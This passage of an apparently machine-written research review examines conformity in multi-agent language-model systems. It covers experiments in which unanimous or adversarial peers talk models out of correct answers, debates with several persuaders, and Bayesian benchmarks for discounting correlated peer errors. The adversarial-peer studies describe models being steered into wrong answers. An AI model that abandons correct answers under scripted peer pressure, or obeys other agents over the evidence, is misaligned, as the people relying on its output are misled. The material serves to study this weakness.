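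On reading comprehension, susceptibility is about 5 percentage points when nine LLMs disagree with the agent and about 25 when nine experts do. Both figures are far below the near-total conformity of some models in the visual tasks. Repetition, the questions and the models may each explain part of that difference.

A group can also influence a model without changing its answer. The models in this experiment always gave their most probable answer, so a group that raised the probability of the wrong answer from 1% to 40% would not have changed the answer given. For Llama 3.3 70B on reading comprehension, Bajaj and Tiganj therefore measured log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Nine LLMs that were wrong shifted the log-odds toward their answer by 3.70, multiplying the odds by about 40. Nine experts shifted them by 7.97, multiplying the odds by about 2,900. A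 model that keeps its answer when a small group disagrees may therefore have shifted a lot and be close to switching.

Another way to separate opponents from text is to keep the number of messages constant. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, always showed six peers and varied how many of them committed to an answer. The others said that they were unsure. Half of the committed peers gave the right answer and half gave wrong ones. The table shows how often each model changed its initial answer, across 2,500 questions:

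| Committed peers | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 44.3% | 9.1% | 44.0% | 25.3% |
| Two | 30.1% | 40.9% | 11.1% | 44.4% | 31.2% |
| Four | 30.0% | 51.4% | 10.9% | 37.3% | 31.5% |
| Six | 31.4% | 60.2% | 13.2% | 39.4% | 34.9% |

Qu and colleagues see diminishing returns in the average across models, as social impact theory predicts, but the individual models do not support that reading well. Nearly all of Qwen's increase comes with the first two committed peers, Mistral's comes later, and Llama changes its answer less often with six committed peers than with none. The committed peers also disagreed with one another, so the experiment shows how the number of peers with definite opinions affects a model's tendency to change its answer, but not how much a growing, united opposition persuades it.

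A unanimous group of six had a much larger effect on most of these models than a divided one. Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its correct answers when all six peers gave the same wrong answer, compared with 4.1% when three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 18.4% and 10.5%.

### When some peers give the right answer

A single ally greatly reduced conformity among Asch's participants. Bellina and colleagues found something similar in the color task with Qwen2.5 32B. When a fifth of the replies were correct, conformity fell markedly, and when half were correct it almost disappeared. They argue that the effect of the group is therefore not an artifact of the prompt. The even split rules out prompt length as the cause, because the prompt is as long as before, but it doesn't rule out repetition, because the wrong letter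 now appears no more often than the right one.

Soffer and colleagues found no such benefit from one ally. They tested 12 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on nine text-based tasks. When seven unlabeled peers all gave the same wrong answer, the models adopted it in 13.3% of trials on average. When one of the seven gave the correct answer instead, the average was 14.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

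This average combines opposite changes. Five of the 12 models, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer, conformed more with one ally than with none. The largest increase was 9.6 percentage points, for Qwen2.5-7B. All four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed less. The researchers then added more allies on eight of the tasks:

| Opponents and allies | 7 and 0 | 6 and 1 | 5 and 2 | 4 and 3 | 3 and 4 |
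|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 billion parameters (2 models) | 27.8% | 29.2% | 25.2% | 15.2% | 3.5% |
| 7 to 14 billion (6 models) | 10.4% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| 27 billion or more (4 models) | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

Soffer and colleagues conclude that the smaller models follow a rule close to counting, abandoning the wrong answer once it is in the minority. For the largest models, the first ally reduces conformity by about 15%, close to the one-seventh reduction in the share of opponents. Later allies reduce conformity faster than they reduce that share. Neither group of models shows the large drop that Asch found with the first ally, so unanimity seems to have no special effect on them.

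The two findings on allies may differ because the models conformed at different rates without an ally. Qwen2.5 32B conformed often in the color task, so an ally could reduce its rate substantially. The large models in the text-based tasks rarely conformed, so even a fully effective ally could have lowered their rate by only about seven points.

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, also varied the size of the majority while keeping the number of peers at six. They tested 11 models from 2024 and earlier on their benchmark, BenchForm, which contains 3,299 multiple-choice questions from a collection of hard reasoning tasks. Their conformity rate is the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly alone but wrongly after seeing the peers' answers. In the simplest condition, where all six peers give the same wrong answer, the rate was 95.3% for Qwen2-7B, 28.9%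 for Qwen2-72B, 24.4% for GPT-4o and 10.0% for Llama3.1-405B.

Weng and colleagues found that larger majorities generally led to higher conformity rates in Llama3-70B and Qwen2-72B. They tested the models in two conditions in which the peers have a track record. In the Trust condition, the majority answers correctly in earlier rounds and wrongly in the last. In the Doubt condition, the majority answers wrongly in earlier rounds and correctly in the last. In both conditions, the remaining peers do the reverse.

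In the last round of the Doubt condition, the majority is right, so a model that errs has rejected the majority's answer. The reported conformity rate for this condition therefore reflects distrust of the majority, not conformity. In the most dramatic result, Llama3-70B's rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the majority shrank from six peers to three. The model probably rejected the correct answer more often when six peers gave it because all six had a record of mistakes. This shows that distrust can grow with the size of a discredited group.

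In the Trust condition, which does test conformity, Qwen2-72B's conformity rate unexpectedly rose from 30.0% to 39.9% when the majority shrank from six to five, according to the paper's text. Weng and colleagues suggest that a lone dissenter can increase conformity. But unlike Asch's ally, this dissenter had given wrong answers in all the earlier rounds, so the model's only supporter was the least reliable peer in the group.

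It is also unclear which condition the figures belong to. The paper's results table gives Qwen2-72B a rate of 30.5% in the Trust condition and 30.0% in Doubt. If the rise occurred in the Doubt condition, the dissenter had been right in the past and was now wrong. Qwen2-72B would then have acted reasonably by following the one peer with a good record.

Soffer and colleagues have clearer evidence that an ally of low standing can increase conformity. In one experiment, they described some peers as certified or trained for safety and others as lacking this credential. A unanimous majority with the credential raised conformity from 13.3% to 23.5%. When one peer without the credential gave the correct answer, conformity rose further, to 35.8%, even though the number of opponents fell from seven to six.

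### Reasoning before answering

Most of these experiments let the model answer with only a letter or a word. In practice, agents usually write out some reasoning before they act, so Soffer and colleagues repeated their tests with an instruction to reason first. Average conformity to seven unlabeled peers halved, from 13.3% to 6.7%. It fell from 27.8% to 14.3% in the smallest models and from 7.1% to 2.6% in the largest.

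Reasoning also made the smallest models less likely to conform to a wrong answer when most peers gave it but, oddly, more likely to when only a minority did. Without reasoning, their conformity fell sharply once the wrong answer was in the minority. With reasoning, it declined gradually as allies joined, and was still 9.9% with four allies against three opponents, compared with 3.5% without reasoning.

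Asking a model to double-check its answer can also increase conformity. When Weng and colleagues did this in the Trust condition, Llama3-70B's conformity rate fell from 44.4% to 22.8%, but Qwen2-72B's rose from 30.5% to 45.0% because it tended to discard its own answer on reflection and adopt the majority's. So a model's response to a group of a given size can depend on whether it reasons before it answers or reviews an answer it has already given.

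### Who the peers are

According to social impact theory, the strength and closeness of the sources matter as well as their number. Bellina and colleagues tested this by changing how the prompt described the participants. Models conformed about 15% more on average when the wrong answers came from scientists, judges or policemen, and less when they came from children or chatbots.

Closeness had a larger effect in some models. Conformity rose by up to about 60% when the prompt gave the model and the participants the same nationality, ethnicity or arbitrary group letter rather than different ones. It fell by up to about 30% when the participants were meters away or had answered minutes earlier. These results agree with the theory about which factors matter, but they don't establish its claim that the factors multiply. A label that added the same amount of conformity at every group size would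 also increase the area under the curve.

The consequences of a vote can matter as much as who the other voters are. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 and two Llama 3.1 models vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. They told each model that it preferred one fruit and that the other participants preferred the other. With four opponents, four of the six models conformed more in a public ballot than in a secret one. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to a public ballot but conformed much more when also told that the vote would count in its performance review. The smaller Llama model didn't conform in any of these conditions.

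Neither fruit is the correct choice, so the models had little reason to treat the others' preferences as evidence. However, the prompt had assigned them the preference they gave up, and an agent may hold more firmly to a conclusion it has reached itself.

Researchers disagree about whether models discount the opinions of other AI systems. The low conformity to "chatbots" in the visual tasks suggests that they do, and Bellina and colleagues suspect that training teaches models to trust human input more. Soffer and colleagues found the opposite, with conformity of 17.4% when the seven opponents were labeled "AI assistants", compared with 13.3% when they had no label and 11.8% when they were labeled "human participants". The difference between human and unlabeled opponents could be due to chance, perhaps because models assume that unlabeled participants in a study are human.

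A difference between the prompts could explain this. Soffer and colleagues told the target that it was an AI assistant and that some participants were AI assistants "like you". Bellina and colleagues labeled the participants but not the target, so their prompt did not present chatbots as part of the target's own group. In their separate experiments on closeness, the target conformed more when it shared a group with the participants, even a meaningless one. A model may therefore favor AI peers when the prompt stresses what they have in common, and discount them otherwise.

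The wording and the task could also contribute. "Chatbot" may suggest a less capable system than "AI assistant", and a model may treat chatbots as worse at judging images than at answering written questions. The choice of models is a less likely explanation, because both teams tested the same three Gemma 3 models.

Whether models seem to discount AI peers also depends on which humans those peers are compared with. In a second experiment, Bajaj and Tiganj had one human and one LLM give opposite answers, and looked at the cases in which a model changed the answer it had given alone. When the human was an expert, 81% to 95% of these changes were toward the human, depending on the type of question, compared with only 28% to 40% when the human was a friend. The models changed their answers in fewer than 13% of cases, so these percentages leave out most of their answers.

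A direct test would compare "chatbots" with "AI assistants" on the same questions, with and without telling the target it is an AI. Running it with the three Gemma 3 models would show whether the label or the sense of a shared group explains the disagreement.

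## Do more arguing persuaders change an agent's mind more often?

Agents that work together usually give reasons for their answers, and more reasons may not sway an agent the way more votes do. In live debates, some models change their minds less often against three or four persuaders than against one. When an agent only reads its peers' arguments and then decides, the peers who disagree with it have a large effect once they form a majority.

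### Debates with one to four persuaders

In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025) gave each agent a "belief box", a part of its prompt that states a belief and its strength from 1 to 5. In each debate, one target started with the right answer and the persuaders shared a wrong one, with every agent's belief set at strength 5. The prompts also told every agent to be very open-minded. The agents debated for four rounds, during which the target reassessed its belief.

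The factual questions were 100 multiple-choice items from MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro. The other debates were about 46 ethical cases, such as whether an insurance agent who sells a policy has acted in bad faith. These cases have no certain answer, so the researchers counted the position that had won an earlier argument as correct. They ran every debate five times, with the same model in every role. The table gives the percentage of targets that changed their belief.

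| Model | Factual, 1 persuader | Factual, 3 | Ethical, 1 persuader | Ethical, 2 | Ethical, 3 | Ethical, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 18.4 | 15.0 | 15.2 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.3 |
| Phi-4 | 18.0 | 15.4 | 35.2 | 31.3 | 40.9 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

On the factual questions, three persuaders did worse than one with every model. The differences were small (13 to 17 debates out of 500), and the difference for Llama-3.3 was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that extra persuaders backfire, but it counts against a large gain from adding them.

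In the ethical cases, the effect of adding persuaders varied by model. Phi-4 changed its mind more often against four persuaders than against one, while Llama-3.3 changed its mind about half as often against four as against one. GPT-4o-mini never changed its mind against one, two or three persuaders. It did so in about two of 230 debates against four, which was enough to produce a statistically significant correlation with group size.

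Bilgin and colleagues describe these results as more uniform than they are. They write that belief change becomes more frequent again with three or four persuaders, implying that larger groups have more influence. Only Phi-4 fits that description well. Llama-3.3's rate rose slightly from two persuaders to three, but it stayed below the rate for one and then fell again. The researchers also count their hypothesis as supported because group size affected the rates, although it raised some and lowered others.

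The experiment had no debates without persuaders, so it can't rule out that some targets changed their belief only because they had to reassess it repeatedly. That would inflate the rates of belief change, but it doesn't explain why those for Phi-4 and Llama-3.3 moved in opposite directions as the group grew.

### Adversaries among five peers

Ko and colleagues found that the number of persuaders had a much stronger effect in a design without debate. The target reads an answer and a one-sentence reason from each of five peers, then makes a final decision. Between zero and five peers are adversaries, told to argue for one particular wrong option, while the others try to answer correctly. The table gives the target's accuracy, in percent, on 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions when the target and peers are the same model.

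| Adversaries | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.1 | 38.8 | 36.4 | 29.9 | 24.7 | 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 46.6 | 46.7 | 45.2 | 31.3 | 18.2 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.6 | 41.5 | 37.2 | 23.1 | 10.7 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.4 | 46.8 | 44.3 | 38.6 | 28.8 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.7 | 58.9 | 56.8 | 48.8 | 35.6 | 25.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 57.9 | 57.1 | 53.9 | 39.4 | 26.8 | 19.5 |
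| Average | 48.7 | 48.3 | 45.6 | 35.2 | 24.1 | 15.4 |

The first adversary barely changes accuracy on average, and the second lowers it by about three percentage points. The third, which gives the adversaries a majority, lowers it by another ten, and the fourth and fifth each lower it by a similar amount. Hao and colleagues saw a similar jump when they varied how many of four peers answered correctly. Accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

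These steps overstate the effect of an extra opponent alone. Ko and colleagues always showed the target five peers, so each new adversary also removed a potential ally and raised the opposing share by 20 percentage points. The prompt also asked the target to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents", so a target that sided with the majority was partly following instructions.

The adversaries had less influence when the target could check the answer itself. Ko and colleagues showed this with BBQ, a test of social bias, using the reasoning model o4-mini as the target and GPT-4o as the adversaries. Some BBQ questions about race and ethnicity don't give enough information to answer, so the correct response is "unknown". On these questions, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 98.6% with two adversaries to 66.8% with three and 27.8% with five. When the text did contain the answer, accuracy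 was 71.7% with five adversaries.

### Better arguments compared with more arguers

Ko and colleagues also varied the quality of the arguments. The target didn't know which model had written them, so any difference had to come from the text. With Qwen2.5 7B as the target and three adversaries of the same model, accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 29.9%. Adding a fourth 7B adversary lowered it to 24.7%. Keeping three adversaries but switching them to the larger Qwen2.5 14B lowered it more, to 22.6%.

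The result is different near the point where a majority forms. With two 7B adversaries, accuracy was 36.4%. Upgrading both to the 14B model lowered it by 3.4 percentage points, while adding a third 7B adversary lowered it by 6.5. The number of weak arguers needed to match one strong arguer therefore varies.

General capability doesn't fully explain which adversaries were persuasive either. Three GPT-4o adversaries misled the 7B target less than the three from Qwen2.5 14B did, leaving it at 25.2%. Ko and colleagues suggest that text from a model's own family persuades it more.

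They tested the effect of argument length by having a single adversary expand its reason from one sentence to three paragraphs. They conclude that one verbose peer can be as disruptive as a larger group of adversaries. This holds for Qwen2.5 7B on the BBQ questions whose text contains the answer, where the longer argument and a second adversary each lowered accuracy by about three points. But for Qwen2.5 14B on the same questions, the longer argument lowered accuracy by about 10 points, while a second adversary lowered it by 16 to 18.

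Rhetorical style mattered less than the number of adversaries. The researchers told three adversaries to stress their credibility, their logic or the emotions at stake. These instructions had no clear additional effect on Qwen2.5 7B. On BBQ questions without a settled answer, they lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B by up to seven points, while adding a fourth adversary lowered it by 22 to 37 points.

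*An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of debaters' number and capability in more than 2,500 debates on five political topics, including basic income and the death penalty. A GPT-4o agent instructed to stay neutral watched debaters argue for and against a proposal and named the most persuasive debater after each of three turns. The study used model size as a measure of capability. It gave each side the advantage in turn because the neutral agent favored one side on some topics even before the debate.

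They conclude that the neutral agent conforms to the majority, and more strongly to the more intelligent side. In their analysis, the effect size was 0.167 for intelligence and 0.068 for the number of debaters. But a side with more debaters also gives the neutral agent more names to choose from. If it picked one of three debaters at random, it would choose the side with two 67% of the time. The table averages the results over which side had the advantage and compares them with random choice.

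| Side | Turns won | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Two debaters against one, equal models | 63% | 67% |
| One larger model against one smaller | 67% | 50% |
| One larger model against two smaller | 62% | 33% |
| Two larger models against one smaller | 79% | 67% |

With equal models, the majority won no more often than chance would predict, so these debates don't show that a second debater makes a side more convincing. Choi and colleagues found that the majority won more often when it grew to four and then eight debaters against one, but picking a debater at random would also raise its share of wins, to 80% and then 89%.

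The advantage of larger models is clearer, although much of it comes from one pairing. In debates with one agent on each side, Qwen2.5-7B beat Qwen2.5-3B in 83% of turns. In the other three pairings, the larger or more capable model won 57% to 63% of turns. The neutral agent had no recorded position to give up, so its choices indicate which arguments it preferred, not how often it changed its mind.

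### Larger groups with the same split

The experiments so far all add debaters to one side, but *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* enlarges both sides together. In its main experiment, 16 of 20 agents privately oppose a policy, such as a ban on gas-powered leaf blowers, and four support it. The opponents read in their prompts that most others seem to be in favor and that they should try to fit in. Eight randomly chosen agents speak in each of two rounds, and every speaker sees the whole conversation so far. Conformity is the percentage of opponents whose public statements are neutral or supportive.

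Across eight models, conformity ranged from 64% to 94%. It remained between 52% and 92% when the prompts mentioned neither the apparent consensus nor the wish to fit in. The paper then varies the size of the group, using GPT-4o-mini and 30 of the 100 scenarios:

| Agents | Opponents and supporters of the policy | Conformity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 and 2 | 64.7% |
| 20 | 16 and 4 | 60.0% |
| 30 | 24 and 6 | 55.3% |
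| 40 | 32 and 8 | 61.2% |

There is no consistent trend, although a test with one model and 30 scenarios could miss a modest one. This result is compatible with Bellina and colleagues' finding that conformity rises as opponents join a unanimous group. In their study, every added agent opposed the target. Here, the mix stays at 80 to 20, so a larger group has more potential voices on both sides in the same proportion.

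Agents in larger groups may not have read more statements. If the number of speakers stayed at eight per round, an agent read at most 15 earlier statements whether the group had 10 members or 40. The prompt template doesn't include the group's size, so agents had little sign that it had grown. The measure also covers only public statements, not private views.

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) compared two-member and three-member debates on 50 survey questions about political and social issues, using newer models such as GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-27B. Members kept their initial answer in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases, depending on the setup. Eight of the nine members changed their answer less often in three-member debates than in two-member ones, even though the larger debates were longer.

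The third member often wasn't an opponent, so this result doesn't show that a second opponent is useless. Without instructions about tone, members strongly agreed with most of the messages they answered. Qian therefore also instructed one member of a pair to oppose the other. Its partner changed its answer in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates. One instructed opponent had little effect on these models, but Qian didn't test the effect of several.

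### Why arguments may add up differently from votes

Extra persuaders may repeat one another's arguments. Suppose there are four good arguments for a position and each persuader picks one at random. One persuader presents one argument, four persuaders present 2.7 different ones on average, and ten present 3.8. If only new arguments mattered, the last six persuaders would contribute about one between them. Bilgin and colleagues noticed that persuaders tended to press their strongest arguments instead of engaging with the target's replies, which fits this explanation.

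Repetition can still be persuasive. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), a single persuader tried to talk a model out of a correct answer over three turns. In the open models, repeating the wrong answer succeeded 76.0% of the time and appealing to evidence succeeded 74.0% of the time. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, evidence succeeded more often than repetition, at 40.9% compared with 32.2%.

A shortage of new reasons should therefore matter more for the two GPT-4o models than for the open models. None of the debate experiments tests this directly by comparing several persuaders who all make the same argument with the same number who each make a different one.

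Most of the peers' influence may also come from their answers rather than their arguments. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, agents changed 37% of their answers without peer information, 46.9% when they saw only their peers' answers, and 50.6% when they also saw the reasoning. The reasoning therefore added less than four points, though the experiment did not vary the number of peers.

More persuaders also produce more text, so their effect could come partly from length, which researchers have tested with a single persuader. Besides the results of Ko and colleagues, *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) attributes a substantial part of the persuasive gain from explicit reasoning to surface features such as length, repeated conclusions and random padding. Qian replaced a peer's message with neutral filler of about the same length and found that content matters too. After a disagreement, Qwen3.8-27B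 rated its earlier position 5.81 out of 7 when it saw the real argument and 6.74 with the filler. For Inkling, another open model, the difference was only 0.13. An experiment could separate the effect of length from that of the number of persuaders by comparing four persuaders who write one paragraph each with one persuader who writes all four.

Finally, a target that takes part in a debate can defend its answer. In Bilgin and colleagues' study, targets did so for four rounds, while in Ko and colleagues' study, they read everything first and answered once. Qian found that Qwen3.8-27B gave the option it went on to choose a probability of 45.9% before the debate and 93.0% once its own answer was part of the conversation. This suggests that an agent that has already committed to an answer may be hard to persuade, however many persuaders it faces.

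But conversation can make a model give in more easily. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that a model is more likely to accept a rebuttal when a user makes it in conversation than when the model judges both sides as a neutral party. More detailed reasoning made the rebuttals more persuasive, yet one casual style of challenge succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 56.1% for a fully reasoned one. Models may defer to users more than to peers, so this doesn't establish how replying affects a debate among agents. None of these experiments tests the same persuaders on both a target that can reply and one that cannot.

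## How far should an agent be moved by a larger number of peers?

In many of the experiments so far, the target's peers were wrong, so every switch counted as a failure. Outside an experiment, an agent usually doesn't know who is right, and each peer who disagrees gives it some reason to doubt its own answer. Probability theory gives a benchmark for how much doubt is reasonable.

### Peers who err independently

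Suppose a question has two options, and an agent is 90% sure that A is correct. Its peers, who get such questions right 70% of the time, answer B. A peer gives this answer 70% of the time if B is correct and 30% of the time if A is correct. By Bayes' rule, each peer who answers B multiplies the odds of B by 70/30, or about 2.3.

The multiplication becomes addition if the agent works with the log-odds of an answer that has probability p:

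log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

An agent that is 50% sure of an answer has log-odds of 0, and one that is 90% sure has log-odds of 2.20. A peer who is right 70% of the time adds 0.85 to the log-odds of the answer it supports, no matter how many peers have already answered.

| Peers who answer B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of A | 2.20 | 1.35 | 0.50 | −0.34 | −1.19 |
| Probability of A | 90% | 79% | 62% | 41% | 23% |

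The agent should switch once three peers disagree with it. Peers who answer A cancel out peers who answer B, so only the difference between their numbers matters. Opposition from 9 of 12 peers, a margin of six, should carry three times the weight of opposition from 3 of 4, a margin of two.

This calculation assumes that the peers are equally reliable and that they err independently, both of one another and of the agent.

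### Peers who make the same mistakes

Peers who learned from the same material tend to be wrong about the same questions. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. A standard formula converts k correlated peers into an effective number of independent ones:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from averaging numerical estimates. If the errors of k estimates each have variance σ² and each pair has correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. For n independent estimates, that variance is σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number, n = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

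With ρ = 0.5, ten peers count as 1.8 independent ones, and no number of peers counts as more than 2. In the example, two independent peers would leave the agent 62% sure of A, so it should not switch however many peers disagree. Correlated errors could therefore justify a curve that levels off after a few opponents, as Asch's did. The steady rise up to ten opponents in some AI agents is harder to justify this way.

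Applying the formula to log-odds is generally an approximation. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) shows that it is exact when peers report numbers whose errors are normally distributed with a common variance and correlation. Yes-or-no answers don't meet this condition. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates exact values for a simple case in which several reports repeat one hidden source's verdict, each with its own random mistakes. When each report is right 65% of the time and ρ = 0.3, three reports that agree are worth 1.70 independent reports, while the formula gives 1.88.

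The gap grows with the number of peers. The table applies both methods to the agent that is 90% sure and its peers who are right 70% of the time.

| Error correlation | Peers needed, by the formula | Peers needed, with one hidden source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 5 | No number is enough |
| 0.3 | 9 | No number is enough |
| 0.5 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

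With a hidden source, more reports can only make it clearer what the source said, and the source may be wrong. At a correlation of 0.2, the source is right 85% of the time, so an agent that is 90% sure of its answer shouldn't switch even if a huge group unanimously disagrees. Other patterns of shared error would give different results at the same correlation, so the effective number is only a rough guide.

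### How often language models err together

Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a leaderboard of four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while picking wrong answers at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

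That figure is a rate of agreement, which doesn't fit into the formula. Several later papers measured ρ itself:

- Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, gave small open models questions that invite common misconceptions.
- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another.
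- Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses is better.

| Models | Error correlation | Most that any number of peers is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one small model (Begin and colleagues) | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| Different small models (Begin and colleagues) | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.8 |
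| Five small open models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 4.8 |

These correlations depend on the task. For one set of rough numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Questions about common misconceptions may also inflate the correlation, because models can learn the same misconceptions from similar text.

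Adding copies of one model therefore adds little evidence. At a correlation of 0.68, two copies provide as much evidence as 1.2 independent peers, and a hundred provide as much as 1.5. When Begin and colleagues enlarged a group of copies from 5 to 40, the effective number of independent peers stayed between 1.41 and 1.48, and the group's accuracy didn't improve. The correlation is partly caused by preference optimization, which trains a model toward answers that people or other models prefer. In one family of models, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

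Adding a different kind of model helps more than adding another of the same kind. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, six leading commercial models were together worth 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small open models raised this to 3.8. The small models were less accurate, but their errors correlated at only 0.07 with those of the commercial models.

In Kohli's results, a single model choosing among three possible answers was right about 68% of the time, and when all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If two such models erred independently and were equally likely to give either wrong answer, they would be right about 90% of the time when they agreed. Agreement among all nine was therefore about as reliable as agreement between two independent models, close to the 2.2 that the formula gives.

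If the target is a copy of its peers, its errors are correlated with theirs too. The example treats the agent's 90% confidence as evidence that its peers lack, but a copy often has no such evidence, so its answer is only one more report. In the hidden-source model of Shao and colleagues, a two-to-one split is equivalent to exactly one report for the majority's side. A copy outvoted by two others should therefore usually switch, but with no more confidence in the new answer than a single report would justify.

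The benchmark can also show whether a measured shift was excessive. In Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment on reading comprehension, nine LLMs that gave the wrong answer moved Llama 3.3 70B's log-odds by 3.70. The models they tested were right 88% to 90% of the time when alone, which corresponds to log-odds of 2.0 to 2.2. Llama moved as far as 1.7 to 1.9 independent peers of that accuracy would justify. Nine peers provide that much evidence when their errors have a correlation of about 0.5, which is within the range measured for language models. The shift was therefore a reasonable response to nine LLMs, even though these nine were wrong.

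### Whether agents can discount shared errors

Some recent models weigh correlated reports almost perfectly when they have all the relevant figures. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports from two sources and stated how reliable and how correlated the reports were. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave a probability within 0.001 of the correct one in nearly every case. Claude Haiku 5.5 put too much weight on agreement. When three reports from one source were certain to be identical, it counted them as almost three independent reports instead of one. GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to its starting probability.

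Simply telling an agent to count each source only once is not a safe remedy. The instruction improved Haiku's answers when the reports from each source were identical, but made them worse when the reports erred independently. Opus and Sol had answered almost perfectly in the independent case, but they also did worse with the instruction because they followed it and ignored useful reports.

An agent in an ordinary group rarely knows how correlated its peers' errors are and generally can't work this out from their messages. Bara proves that identical sets of reports can justify different conclusions, depending on whether the reports come from the same evidence. He also had a model read the same document repeatedly and combined its estimates as if they were independent. The calculated range contained the true value 94% of the time with one estimate, but only 26% of the time with 32, because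 the range became too narrow.

### Following peers who are right or wrong

If an agent's confidence reflects its accuracy, peers should find it easier to correct its mistakes than to talk it out of correct answers. Qu and colleagues tested both in their experiment with six scripted peers. A harmful revision changes a correct answer to a wrong one, and a beneficial revision does the reverse. The table shows how often each occurred when the peers were unanimous and when they were mixed, with three giving the correct answer and the other three each giving a different wrong one.

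| Model | Harmful, mixed peers | Harmful, all peers wrong | Beneficial, mixed peers | Beneficial, all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All models | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct, because unanimous peers raised harmful revision by 47 percentage points over mixed peers and beneficial revision by only 19. But this comparison exaggerates the difference. The correct answer had the most support in the mixed groups, which probably kept harmful revision low and already encouraged beneficial revision. Under unanimous peers, the two rates are closer, at 62.9% for harmful revision and 51.5% for beneficial revision, and Qwen revised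 its answer nearly every time in both cases.

A fairer comparison uses only models that were initially wrong. They switched to their peers' unanimous answer about equally often whether it was another wrong answer (56.8% of the time) or the correct one (52.7%). These figures include trials in which one peer had a title such as "team leader". Near-equal rates still fall short of the benchmark, because an agent that knows something about the question should accept the correct answer more readily.

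Qu and colleagues varied how many peers committed to an answer, but they reported only the total rate of revision. The experiment therefore doesn't show how harmful and beneficial revisions each grow with the number of peers.

Prompts that encouraged reasoning made the models more stubborn in both directions:

| Prompt | Harmful revision, all peers wrong | Beneficial revision, all peers right |
|---|---|---|
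| Ordinary | 63.9% | 52.7% |
| Think step by step | 36.5% | 32.5% |
| Reflect, then revise | 41.2% | 33.4% |

Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the peers are right. Step-by-step reasoning prevented about 27 harmful revisions and about 20 beneficial ones per 100 opportunities for each. If unanimous peers were wrong as often as they were right, the reasoning would therefore help. But among agents that are equally accurate and usually right, one that disagrees with all the others is more likely to be wrong than they are. In such a group, revising less often could lower accuracy, unless the reasoning also improved the agents' first answers.

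The same trade-off appears in live discussions. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 human group chats with discussions among three LLM agents on the Wason task, in which groups decide which cards to turn over to test a rule. The agents were Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Discussion raised the average score by 0.12 in the human groups, from 0.59 to 0.71, and by 0.02 to 0.12 in the LLM groups, depending on the models.

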